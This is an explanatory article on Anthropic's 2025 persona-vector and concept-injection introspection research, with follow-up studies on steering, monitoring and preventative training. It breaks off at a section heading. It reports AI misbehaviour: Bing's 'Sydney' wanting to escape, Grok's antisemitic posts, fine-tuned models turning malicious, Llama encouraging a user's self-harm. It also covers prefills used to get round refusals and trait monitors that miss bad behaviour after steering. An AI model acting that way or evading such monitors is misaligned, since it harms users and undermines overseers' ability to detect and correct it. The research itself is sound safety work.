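# Anthropic's 2025 research on persona vectors and model introspection

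## The two studies and the technique they share

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published two studies of what happens inside a large language model while it produces text. A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a great deal of writing to predict what comes next, and chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on one. In the first study, on character, researchers looked for the internal activity that goes with a trait such as flattery or malice, and found that they could turn the trait up or down by adding or subtracting that activity. In the second, on self-knowledge, a researcher planted concepts in Claude's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything, and some of the time it did. Both studies depend on a fairly simple technique called steering, and much of the argument about them is over what steering can prove.

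### Shifting characters and invented self-descriptions

The persona study appeared on 1 August 2025. Participants in the Anthropic Fellows program led it, according to Anthropic's post *Persona vectors* (2025). The education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *Toward Steering LLM Personality* that Runjin Chen worked on it with colleagues at Anthropic, UT Austin, UC Berkeley and the safety lab Constellation, among others. The researchers wanted to know what in a network produces a character trait, and whether developers could use the answer to monitor and correct a model. They tested two small models that anyone can download for free, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rather than Claude models.

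Chatbots sometimes change character without warning, which is the problem behind the work. In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine. According to Fortune (2023), within days it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that its real name was Sydney. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies on the platform X and at one point called itself "MechaHitler".

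Accounts of what triggered the Grok episode differ. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked it to a new line in Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before every conversation) that told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. In a statement covered by Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed outdated code that left Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. Either could be right, but neither explains why such a change would alter the whole character of the replies, which is what Anthropic wanted to understand.

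Jack Lindsey published the second study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, in October 2025 as its sole author. VentureBeat describes Lindsey as a neuroscientist on Anthropic's interpretability team, which tries to work out how neural networks compute. Lindsey tested nine Claude models: Haiku 3, Sonnet 3, Opus 3, Haiku 3.5, the newer Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

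A chatbot will readily describe its own thoughts, but the description may be made up. Training text is full of people reporting on their minds, so a model can imitate introspection without consulting anything inside itself. Even a true answer is weak evidence of introspection. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because it learned the phrase in training. More conversation won't separate real reports from imitations, so Lindsey put a known concept into the network and checked whether the model's report changed to match.

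### Activations, layers and post-training

Language models acquire their habits through training, not from rules written by hand. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the developers admitted that these habits arrive "inscrutable to us". Training produces a model's weights, the billions of fixed numbers that define it. Both studies read and alter the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes anew each time it processes a piece of text.

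*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) describes how a language model generates text. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. "Cat" might become token number 1777, with a vector that starts with 0.41. The vectors pass through a series of layers (28 in Qwen 2.5-7B), and each layer mixes in information from the surrounding tokens. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

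The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, preferred this name to the common "embedding", partly because they believe that part of the vector is often reserved for information about tokens at other positions. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer reads from the stream, does its computation and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. Steering works because a researcher who adds a vector at layer 20 is doing what layer 20 already does, and the later layers read the sum.

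It is less obvious that a trait like sycophancy should correspond to a vector. The idea goes back to work on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". Braun distinguishes the weak claim that some features lie along directions in activation space from the strong claim that nearly all of them do. Plenty of evidence supports the weak claim, but Braun judges the strong one almost certainly false. The two Anthropic studies depend only on the weak claim, but it must hold for the traits and concepts they examine.

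Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token across a large body of text, and post-training turns that predictor into an assistant, using example answers and people's preferences between answers. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) argue that post-training largely determines what a model will and will not do. They also argue that prompting alone doesn't reveal which behaviours a model hides or resists, so they audit open models with persona vectors instead. Lindsey had a related worry that an older Claude model might fail an introspection test merely because post-training had made it prone to refuse the task. The study therefore included unreleased "helpful-only" variants, which start from the same pretrained network but went through post-training designed to avoid refusals.

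### Subtract, project, add

The technique has three steps, and the first is a subtraction. Researchers collect activations from text that shows a trait and from text that does not, average each group, and take the difference:

v = (mean with the trait) − (mean without it)

Subtraction should cancel whatever the two groups have in common, such as grammar and general subject matter. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used this method for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. They gave the model 50 moral dilemmas, each under five prompts that encouraged altruism and five that discouraged it. A second model scored the responses for altruism from 0 to 100, and they kept only the pairs in which the altruistic response scored 50 or more and its opposite scored less than 50. Then they averaged the activations over the tokens of each response and took the difference between the two groups.

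Lindsey's main method for making a concept vector is simpler. To make one for bread, Lindsey prompts the model with "Tell me about bread", records the activations at the last token before the reply, and subtracts the average activations for 100 other words.

Step two measures new activations along v. The projection of an activation vector h is

s = (h · v) / |v|

where h · v means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding up the products, and |v| is the length of v. A high value means that h reaches far in the direction of the trait. (Sun and Zhang skip the division, which changes the scale and nothing else.)

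Step three is the steering itself:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the trait.

An example with invented numbers shows all three steps. Imagine a model whose residual stream is only two numbers wide. Two flattering responses have average activations of (4, 6) and (6, 6), and two plain ones have (1, 3) and (3, 1). The group means are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so v = (3, 4), which has length 5. Now a new response comes in with h = (4, 2). Its projection is (4 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 5 = 4.0. On the same scale the plain mean sits at 2.8 and the flattering mean at 7.8, so the new response looks mostly plain. Steering moves it as follows:

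| α | h′ | Projection of h′ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (1, −2) | −1.0 |
| 0 | (4, 2) | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | (5.5, 4) | 6.5 |
| 1 | (7, 6) | 9.0 |

At α = 0.5 the activation lands a little short of the flattering mean. At α = 1 it overshoots both of the flattering examples that went into v, so the model is working with activations unlike any in the data. This problem also occurs in real models. When Sun and Zhang increased the strength towards 5 in either direction, the responses became less coherent and occasionally switched between English and Chinese.

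An average can also hide variation among the examples. Pairing the invented responses in order gives the differences (3, 3) and (3, 5), which point in nearly the same direction. Braun tested 36 behaviours in an older Llama model and found that steering was more reliable when the differences pointed in similar directions. When the directions vary widely, the average describes few of the examples well.

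### Why steering tests cause

A projection can show only that a direction and a trait tend to occur together. The network may use the direction to produce flattery, or a prompt that asks for praise may cause both the flattery and the activity along the direction, with the direction itself having no effect. Steering can distinguish these cases because it changes only the activations and keeps the prompt fixed. In Sun and Zhang's version of the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give away. Given the same prompt, it gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with the altruism vector added at strength 3. Anthropic does the same kind of check by adding the "evil" vector, which makes the model start talking about unethical acts.

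So adding v causes the behaviour, but Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that steering cannot show whether the model relies on v when it behaves that way on its own. For small α, the model's output scores change by roughly αJv, where the matrix J records how sensitive each output is to each activation. If some other vector v₀ has no effect on the outputs, so that Jv₀ = 0, then v + v₀ steers exactly as v does, and behaviour alone cannot show which of the two the model uses.

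Their experiments also support this. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they built two sentiment vectors by different methods. The vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54, where −1 means exactly opposite), yet the steered outputs scored almost alike. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two vectors that both had very little effect would also score alike. The algebraic argument is stronger, at least for small α and where such ignored directions exist.

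### What else a vector may carry

The subtraction keeps every difference between the two groups of text, including unintended ones. If the invented model's first coordinate tracks flattery and its second tracks cheerfulness, then v = (3, 4) has a larger cheerfulness component than flattery component, whatever its label, because the flattering examples also happened to be cheerful. A response at (0, 5) contains no flattery, but its projection is 4.0, the same as that of the response at (4, 2), so a developer watching the projection could not tell the two responses apart.

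In practice, steering a model on one trait can also change others. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a "happiness" vector made a model more willing to comply with harmful requests, and another case in which steering on awareness of gender bias made age bias worse. Sometimes the side effect is modest. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering towards "nervous" raised that score by 83.8 points and the score for "careless" by 15.4. *PERSONA* reasonably counts this as well-targeted steering, but a side effect nearly a fifth the size of the main effect would matter if the second trait were dangerous.

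Sometimes a vector captures little of its intended meaning. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) covers a task in which models judge whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. On the contradiction items, success nearly always meant answering "contradiction" and failure meant answering "entailment". A vector built from successes and failures therefore captured a preference for one label over the other rather than the intended reasoning. Sun and Zhang found a subtler version of this problem with a forgiveness vector. Adding it led a grader model to rate the steered model as more forgiving, but in a game with a partner who had previously cheated, the steered model sent the partner less money and talked about rebuilding confidence carefully.

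Lindsey accepts that the concept vectors in the introspection study "may carry other meanings for the model besides the one we intend". This is a problem because the key question put to Claude is yes-or-no, and a vector that happened to make Claude more likely to answer "yes" would look like one it had noticed.

### Two uses of one technique

The persona researchers use steering to change a model's behaviour. They subtract a trait's vector from a finished model to suppress the trait, or add it during further training so that the training puts less pressure on the model to acquire the trait. They judge the result by the model's behaviour and how much ability it has lost.

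Lindsey calls the same operation concept injection and uses it to test introspection. While the vector for "bread" is present in the activations, he asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. A model that just starts talking about bread fails, since any steered model might do that. To pass, it must report the injection before mentioning bread, so that it can't have inferred the answer from its own words. Opus 4.1 did this on about 20% of trials at the best settings. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Lindsey adds that injection puts a model in a situation unlike any it meets in training or deployment, so it is hard to know how far the result applies to ordinary conversation.

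## Persona vectors: finding, monitoring and changing character traits

A developer supplies a trait's name and a short description, and software builds the persona vector automatically. Anthropic calls this automation a key part of the method because, in principle, it can produce a vector for any trait that words can define. The researchers mostly studied evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up information), with some experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

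### From a description to a vector

The pipeline first turns the description into prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining steps, which are the same filtering and subtraction that Sun and Zhang used for altruism. One question used for evil is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) gives taking the cash and returning the empty wallet as an answer that would count as evil. The software repeats the subtraction at every layer, and the vectors from the middle and later layers usually steer best.

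The method does not work for every trait. When Zeng and colleagues put the word "evil" in the system prompt of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the model refused to write the evil examples. Without those examples, there was no evil average to subtract the other group's average from.

The Anthropic researchers tested each vector by steering the model with it. The sycophancy vector made the model flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made it invent facts. In *PERSONA*, every vector also induced its trait, and the scores rose steadily with steering strength.

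These checks are fairly easy to pass because they use questions written to bring the trait out. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tests 36 vectors on two ordinary tasks, summarising and writing emails, where the traits came through much more weakly. Combining up to four vectors weakened the traits further and made the text less coherent. A vector can therefore pass the steering check and still control a trait poorly in everyday work.

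### Monitoring a model's character

The first use of a persona vector is to measure how strongly a model is expressing a trait. Anthropic's researchers wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, paired them with various questions, and measured how far the model's activations projected onto the vector. When a prompt led to an evil, sycophantic or hallucinated response, the projection was already high before the response began, so a developer could in theory intervene before the user sees anything.

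The prompts in this experiment openly pushed the trait up or down, though, so anyone reading them could have made much the same forecast. Monitoring is more valuable when a model's character shifts without anyone asking it to, but the evidence there is less encouraging. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted trait vectors again while models played other characters, and found that the same trait (assertiveness, for example) had a different representation under each one. Vectors taken from the default assistant may therefore become less accurate as the model moves away from that character.

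### How flawed data changes a character

Anthropic's second use of persona vectors concerns fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. A model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can become malicious in unrelated conversations. This discovery, called emergent misalignment, motivated the work. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), researchers at Imperial College London got similar results with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. OpenAI saw emergent misalignment in its reasoning model o3-mini after rewarding incorrect answers in a narrow domain. In its written reasoning, the retrained model occasionally described itself as a misaligned character instead of ChatGPT.

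The Anthropic researchers built datasets to change models' personalities. One, "Mistake GSM8K II", contains mistaken answers to maths questions but no overt malice. Models trained on it became more evil and sycophantic, and hallucinated more. The researchers report in their summary of the paper that personality changes after fine-tuning correlated strongly with shifts along the matching persona vectors, whether or not anyone had intended the changes.

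The researchers then looked for a way to train a model on the data without it acquiring the traits. Subtracting the vector from the finished model's activations suppressed the trait but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge. They also tried preventative steering, which adds the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning and removes it before deployment. This limited the traits with little or no loss on MMLU.

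### Why adding evil can prevent it

Anthropic compares preventative steering to a vaccine. Fine-tuning changes the weights until the model gives high probability to the training responses. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that evil responses become most probable when the activations project 8 units along the evil vector, and that the model's own activations project 2. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to raise the projection to about 8, and it stays there in later conversations. If a developer adds 6 units along the vector during training, the activations are already at 8, so fine-tuning doesn't need to change the weights in that direction. When the developer removes the added vector, the projection returns to 2, and the model keeps whatever else it learned from the data.

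Now suppose the developer adds 9 units instead. The total is 11, which is too far, so training pushes the weights the other way, towards −1. When the developer removes the vector, the model is less evil than it was before training.

Grant and colleagues found that this overshoot is a large part of how the method works in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on evil data and computed the gradient, which gives the direction training would move each activation. The gradient pointed slightly towards evil without steering, and away from evil when they added the vector at strength 2. After ordinary training, the model's activations projected 5.7 units further along the evil vector than the original model's, but after preventative steering they projected 7.0 units less far than the original's.

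Two more of their results are hard to explain by relief of pressure alone. If the vector only supplied what the evil text required, the steered model should predict that text better than the unsteered one. It did so at strengths up to 1, but at strength 2 it predicted the text worse, about as badly as with a random vector of the same length. The protection kept improving anyway:

| Steering strength during training | Evil score afterwards (0–100) |
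|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7 |
| 1 | 63.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 |
| 9 | 2.8 |

The researchers also took a model that was already evil and trained it on more evil data. Training with the vector added left the model 61.0 points less evil than training without it. If the vector only relieved the pressure to become more evil, the model should have stayed roughly as evil as it was, so something must also have been making it less evil.

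To test the push directly, the researchers forced the gradient's component along the evil vector to point away from evil during one pass through the data, without any steering. The evil score was 0.5 instead of 90.0. Forcing the component towards evil on harmless data produced a score of 97.7, though that model was also barely coherent. The push only partly explains why preventative steering works. When the researchers removed this component during preventative steering, the evil score rose from 23.6 to 43.2, still well below the score of an undefended model.

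The model doesn't simply learn to be evil when the extra vector is present and behave normally when it isn't. If it did, almost any vector should work as the cue, but a random vector left 98% of the trait in place and a sycophancy vector left 95%. However, changing the system prompt at test time removed most of the evil that remained after training, which suggests that the model had partly tied the behaviour to its training context. A developer who tests only in new contexts could miss this remaining behaviour.

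### What preventative steering costs

MMLU measures general knowledge, and a method could leave that alone while blocking the very things a developer wants the model to learn. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested this with 1,000 facts from after Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's training cutoff. Teaching a model new facts may also teach it to state things it isn't sure of, and here it did increase hallucination. They compared the two methods at the strength each needed to bring hallucination back down to its original level:

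| Method | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before training | about 6% |
| Fine-tuning, no steering | 93% |
| Preventative steering | 79% |
| Subtracting the vector afterwards | 37% |

Preventative steering is clearly the better of the two, although losing 14 points is a real drawback. Chen and Arditi also tried it on correct medical answers, where there was no bad trait to prevent. Evil stayed near zero, sycophancy and hallucination fell to about zero, and MMLU scores barely changed.

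To measure the loss of harmless learning in a different way, Grant and colleagues wrote all the evil training responses in capital letters. Ideally the model would learn to write in capitals without becoming evil. At strength 2, the evil score fell from 91.9 to 37.5, but the share of capitals also fell, from 99.4% to 50.8%. Strengths of 3 and above stopped nearly all the evil but also blocked the capitals.

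The most direct challenge to the MMLU argument is about safety. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on three models and added tests of whether the models refuse harmful requests. One test, HarmBench, measures the share of attacks that get a harmful answer. The table compares fine-tuning without steering to fine-tuning with steering at the highest strength they used, 3.

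| Model | Vector | Trait score left at strength 3 | HarmBench attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |

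MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points within any series, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed these changes. The hallucination vector affected refusals much more than it affected hallucination. Most of the change in refusals was an improvement, and part of it may have been the reversal of earlier damage, because fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have made refusals worse.

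The sycophancy results are less clear. Each point is a single run, so the small rise on Llama could easily be noise, and a second safety test, XSTest, moved the other way there. But on Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with XSTest's unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%, while HarmBench didn't change. The large drops with the hallucination vector are much harder to attribute to chance, since they appeared in all three models.

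Tang and colleagues also disagree with Chen and Arditi about whether the method works on hallucination. At strength 1.25, Chen and Arditi brought hallucination back to its original level, while Tang and colleagues still measured more than 96% on every model. Chen and Arditi steered at every layer and taught true facts, whereas Tang and colleagues steered at one layer and used data meant to cause hallucination. Either difference could account for the gap. Grant and colleagues, who also steered at one layer, got a similarly weak result on Qwen2.5-7B, where the hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

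According to *Scientists want to prevent AI from going rogue* (2025), which summarises an NBC News report, some safety researchers worry that training a model with a bad vector could inadvertently teach it to get around its developers' goals. None of the experiments above shows a model doing that. A more concrete problem, based on Grant and colleagues' measurements, is that a developer who trains with a vector and then monitors with the same one may see a low projection even when the model behaves badly. After preventative steering at strength 2, the model's projection onto the evil vector was lower than the original model's, yet it scored 33.3 for evil.

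### Flagging data before training

It would be simpler to leave the bad data out, which is the third use. The obvious approach is to project each training response onto the persona vector and drop the high scorers, but that would catch responses the model would have given anyway. Anthropic's researchers instead use the projection difference. They take the projection of the training response and subtract the projection of the model's own response to the same prompt. Three invented examples for sycophancy show what this changes:

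| Prompt | Training response | Model's own response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a birthday card | 7.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Review my weak essay | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| How long do I boil an egg? | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

The card has the highest raw projection, but the model already writes effusive birthday cards, so it would learn little from another one. The essay review is the dangerous example because it is much more flattering than what the model would have written. Averaging the differences gives 1.0 for the whole dataset. Anthropic's researchers found that this average, computed before training, predicted well which of their datasets would induce which traits.

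The researchers also tested the method on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. They trained models on the samples with the highest projection differences, the samples with the lowest, and a random selection. Compared with random samples, the high samples increased the trait and the low ones typically reduced it. This held even after another language model had removed every sample that openly showed the trait, so the method found samples that the filter missed. For example, some requests for romantic or sexual roleplay scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions encouraged hallucination.

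This is probably the best supported of the three uses, since the researchers trained on the flagged data and checked what happened. It requires the model to generate its own answer to every prompt in the dataset, which takes a lot of compute for a large dataset. The test also compared extremes, so it gives weaker evidence about samples in the middle.

### Where the traits come from and which ones resist

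Surprisingly, fine-tuning a model on wrong maths answers can make it evil. One plausible reason is that the network already contains an evil character, which fine-tuning only has to activate. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for persona vectors in 17 saved stages of the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. A partly trained network can't follow a system prompt, so they had it continue descriptions of a character called Alex, who "operates with intent to cause harm". Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and still steered the finished assistant.

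The early vectors only roughly matched those at the end of pretraining, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Evil developed early, while humour had barely emerged by the end. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results, except that most of its early evil vectors hardly affected the finished assistant. So post-training seems to adjust how strongly a model expresses these traits more than it creates them, at least for the four traits tested in these two models.

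Some traits barely respond to steering. Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, scoring each out of 100 with and without steering. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it. A trait was steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10, and intractable if it started low and stayed there or if the pipeline produced no usable vector. All nine task-related traits, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Of 19 general personality traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen3-8B but only seven in gpt-oss-20b, where four were intractable and the pipeline produced no vector for evil.

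"Natural" is a slightly misleading label, because a trait that starts at 90 has little room to rise and may still depend on its vector. The difference between the two models is more informative, because it means a developer can't assume that a vector that works well in one model will have a useful counterpart in another. Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of the general traits. Two steerable traits sometimes cancelled each other out, but this never happened when one of the pair was natural.

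### The Assistant Axis

Anthropic's summary of the persona study left open how many dimensions the space of all personas has. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this question in larger open models, namely Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters and computed a vector for each character with a pipeline similar to the persona study's. Between 4 and 19 dimensions captured 70% of the variation among the characters. The dimension that captured the most variation ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as evaluators and analysts. The model's default character sat near the professional end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average activations of the default assistant minus the average over all the other characters.

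A persona vector can only detect the trait it was built for, while the Assistant Axis measures how far a model has moved from its usual character, whichever character it takes on. In simulated conversations, coding and writing help kept the models near the assistant end of the axis, while therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI drew them away. The further a model had moved after playing a character in one turn, the more often it answered a harmful request in the next, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance did not fully predict harm, since demons gave more harmful answers than angels even though both roles were about equally far from the assistant.

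To hold a model in place, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which changes the activations only when they fall below a threshold τ on the axis:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2v and brings the projection up to 5. If the projection is 6, nothing changes. Ordinary steering adds the same amount whatever the projection is, which is one reason to expect this method to do less damage to the model's abilities.

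When prompts asked the model to play a dangerous character, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% (roughly 50% according to Anthropic's post about the work), with no overall loss on four ability tests. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold based on results from these same tests, so the benefit on new prompts may be smaller. Capping also worked in a few longer conversations. In one, it stopped Llama from encouraging a distressed user's thoughts of self-harm, which Llama had done without capping after drifting into the role of the user's romantic companion.

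## The concept injection experiments on Claude

The idea for the introspection study came partly from an earlier steering demonstration. In 2024 Anthropic briefly released Golden Gate Claude, a model in which researchers had turned up the internal activity representing the Golden Gate Bridge until the model mentioned the bridge in almost every reply. *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes how one user asked for an apple pie recipe without the bridge. The model gave a few steps, included the bridge in the baking instructions anyway, and then wrote "Whoops, let me start over". Lindsey wondered whether a model that notices its own odd output could also notice the odd activity behind it.

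The model can notice its output more easily, because it can read what it has just written. Lindsey therefore needed a definition of introspection that excludes reading one's own output.

### Four criteria for introspective awareness

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a model shows introspective awareness if it describes some aspect of its internal state and the description meets four criteria:

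| Criterion | Requirement | A self-report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true. | A model claims to know something it doesn't know. |
| Grounding | The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would change it. | A model repeats the learned phrase "a transformer-based language model". |
| Internality | The state's influence runs inside the network and not through text the model has already written. | A steered model works out its obsession by reading its own last few sentences. |
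| Metacognitive representation | The model registers a fact about its state before or while it reports it. | A model begins "I am thinking about", and an injected vector then tips the next word to "love". |

The "love" report is true, it would change if the injected vector changed, and the model didn't infer it from earlier text. But the model would have started the sentence the same way without the vector, and it had no internal representation of having a thought about love until it produced the word.

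Lindsey doesn't demonstrate the fourth criterion directly, and calls this an important limitation. The indirect evidence comes from asking the model whether it notices anything unexpected. Injecting the concept "love" can make the model say "love", but it isn't obvious why it would make the model answer "yes" to that question. To answer "yes", the model has to turn the presence of the concept into a judgement about it, even if the judgement is only that the concept doesn't fit the conversation. This reasoning fails if injection pushes the model towards "yes" in some other way, so Lindsey ran a control with unrelated yes-or-no questions.

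Other researchers define introspection differently. Comșa and Shanahan require only an accurate report that is causally linked to the state it describes, so a model that learned about itself by studying its own transcripts would qualify. Song and colleagues object that an outsider could do the same. They require introspection to be more reliable than any method that takes no more computation and is available to an outsider without special knowledge. Lindsey finds their position more convincing.

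### Asking Claude whether it notices a thought

In the main experiment, the user tells the model that they are an interpretability researcher who can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on half the trials. The user then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what it is about. The injection begins at the line break before this question and continues throughout the reply.

Lindsey used vectors for 50 words, among them dust, bread, secrecy and algorithms. He tried four strengths at layers spread through the network, with 50 trials for each combination, and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the replies. To pass, the model had to reply coherently, claim to notice a thought, and name the right concept or a closely related one. It could not name the concept before claiming to notice a thought. When Lindsey injected "constellations", for example, Opus 4.1 said it detected an injected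 thought, then mentioned Orion and the Big Dipper.

Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at a strength of 2 and at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Opus 4 did about as well at its best settings. In 100 control trials without an injection, the production models (the versions Anthropic offers to customers) produced no false positives.

Twenty per cent of 50 trials is only ten passes, so the standard error is about 6 percentage points, and reporting the best of many settings inflates any model's score. Still, luck is unlikely to explain the results, because a model guessing at random would rarely name the right word, and zero false positives in 100 trials suggests a true false-positive rate below about 3%. Lindsey told VentureBeat that the experiments were "kind of on hard mode", since nothing in Claude's training had prepared it for the task.

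The grading rule is looser than it first appears. The grader's instructions accept "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" the word, which is uncomfortably close to the "love" case. This may have made little difference, since most of the successful replies that Lindsey prints open with an explicit claim to notice something, but the 20% could include some weaker passes.

The model failed in several ways. At low strengths it usually noticed nothing. Sometimes it denied noticing anything even though the concept appeared in its reply, as when it reported no injected thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". At high strengths the concept dominated the model's output. With the vector for vegetables, the model lost track of what it was and said that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". After injection in later layers, the model sometimes denied any injection, described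 its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported a thought about amphitheatres. That reply fails the test because the model had already written the word when it reported the thought.

### What Claude could detect, and which models could do it

Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but it also had some success with famous people, countries, concrete nouns and verbs. Random vectors were much harder to detect. The model noticed none until Lindsey made them as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it noticed them on only 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals at strength 4.

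Random and reversed vectors have no known meaning, but the model still named concepts for them, such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", in no visible pattern. Lindsey suspects that it made them up. Detection and identification may therefore be separate abilities, since a model can correctly report that a vector was injected without being able to identify it.

Post-training made a large difference. Models with only pretraining often reported injections that hadn't happened, and none of them named injected concepts more often than it raised false alarms. Some of the helpful-only variants also had many false positives. Opus 4's variant most often claimed to detect "apple" or "elephant" when Lindsey had injected nothing. The production models may therefore have avoided false positives partly because training made them reluctant to claim inner experiences, a reluctance that would also make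 them miss some real injections.

The prompt matters too, because the model learns from it what to look for. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without mentioning injected thoughts. Injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested introspection. In one of them, with "amphitheaters" injected, the model described "architectural spaces layered within my processing". Because the ability nearly disappears without that guidance, it wouldn't be much use for finding problems nobody has thought to ask about.

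### Telling a thought from the text on the page

Lindsey made concept vectors from the activations that text produces, so injecting one might have the same effect on the model as reading the word. To test this, he gave the model an unrelated sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and injected a concept such as bread on the sentence's tokens. In separate prompts, he asked the model either to say what word it thought about while reading the sentence or to repeat the sentence exactly.

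Every model Lindsey compared could often name the injected concept and also repeat the sentence correctly, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. A model that mistook the injection for text should have garbled the sentence. The grader matched each reported word to one of ten options, so chance accuracy on the naming task was 10%.

This rules out the simplest version of the worry, but it is weaker evidence of introspection than the main experiment. When asked what word is on its mind, the model can say whatever is most active, as in the "love" case, without noticing anything odd. The result also depends on wording, since Opus performed much worse without the instruction "Answer immediately". Lindsey treats it as proof that the ability exists and makes no claim about how general it is.

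### Words put in Claude's mouth

Some programming interfaces let users write part of Claude's reply and have the model continue from there. People use these prefills to get round Claude's refusals, so it is useful for a model to recognise words that aren't its own. Lindsey again asked Claude for the word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether Claude had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Claude usually apologised and called it an accident.

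Lindsey then repeated the exchange with the vector for "bread" injected on the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled word. The model often said it had meant to say "bread", and it invented a reason why bread had come to mind. As a control, Lindsey injected the vector for a different word to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect.

The most informative control changed only the timing. Lindsey injected the vector later, on the tokens of the question about whether the word was an accident, and this did not reduce the apologies in the same way. If the vector merely made the model more favourable to bread, or more likely to defend the word, a late injection should have worked at least as well as an early one. Since only the early one worked, the model must have been using its activations from before the word appeared. It can't have relied on rereading the conversation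 and working out again what it would have said, because the text was the same in every condition.

Lindsey thinks the model checks the word against a plan for what to say, stored in those earlier activations, but this is less certain. The injection might instead have changed how the model interpreted the sentence, so that "bread" later fit as a response. The model could still copy the sentence, but that shows only that the injection hadn't overwritten the words. In either case, the model's report depends on its earlier internal state and is wrong about what happened, because Lindsey chose the word.

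### Thinking about aquariums on request

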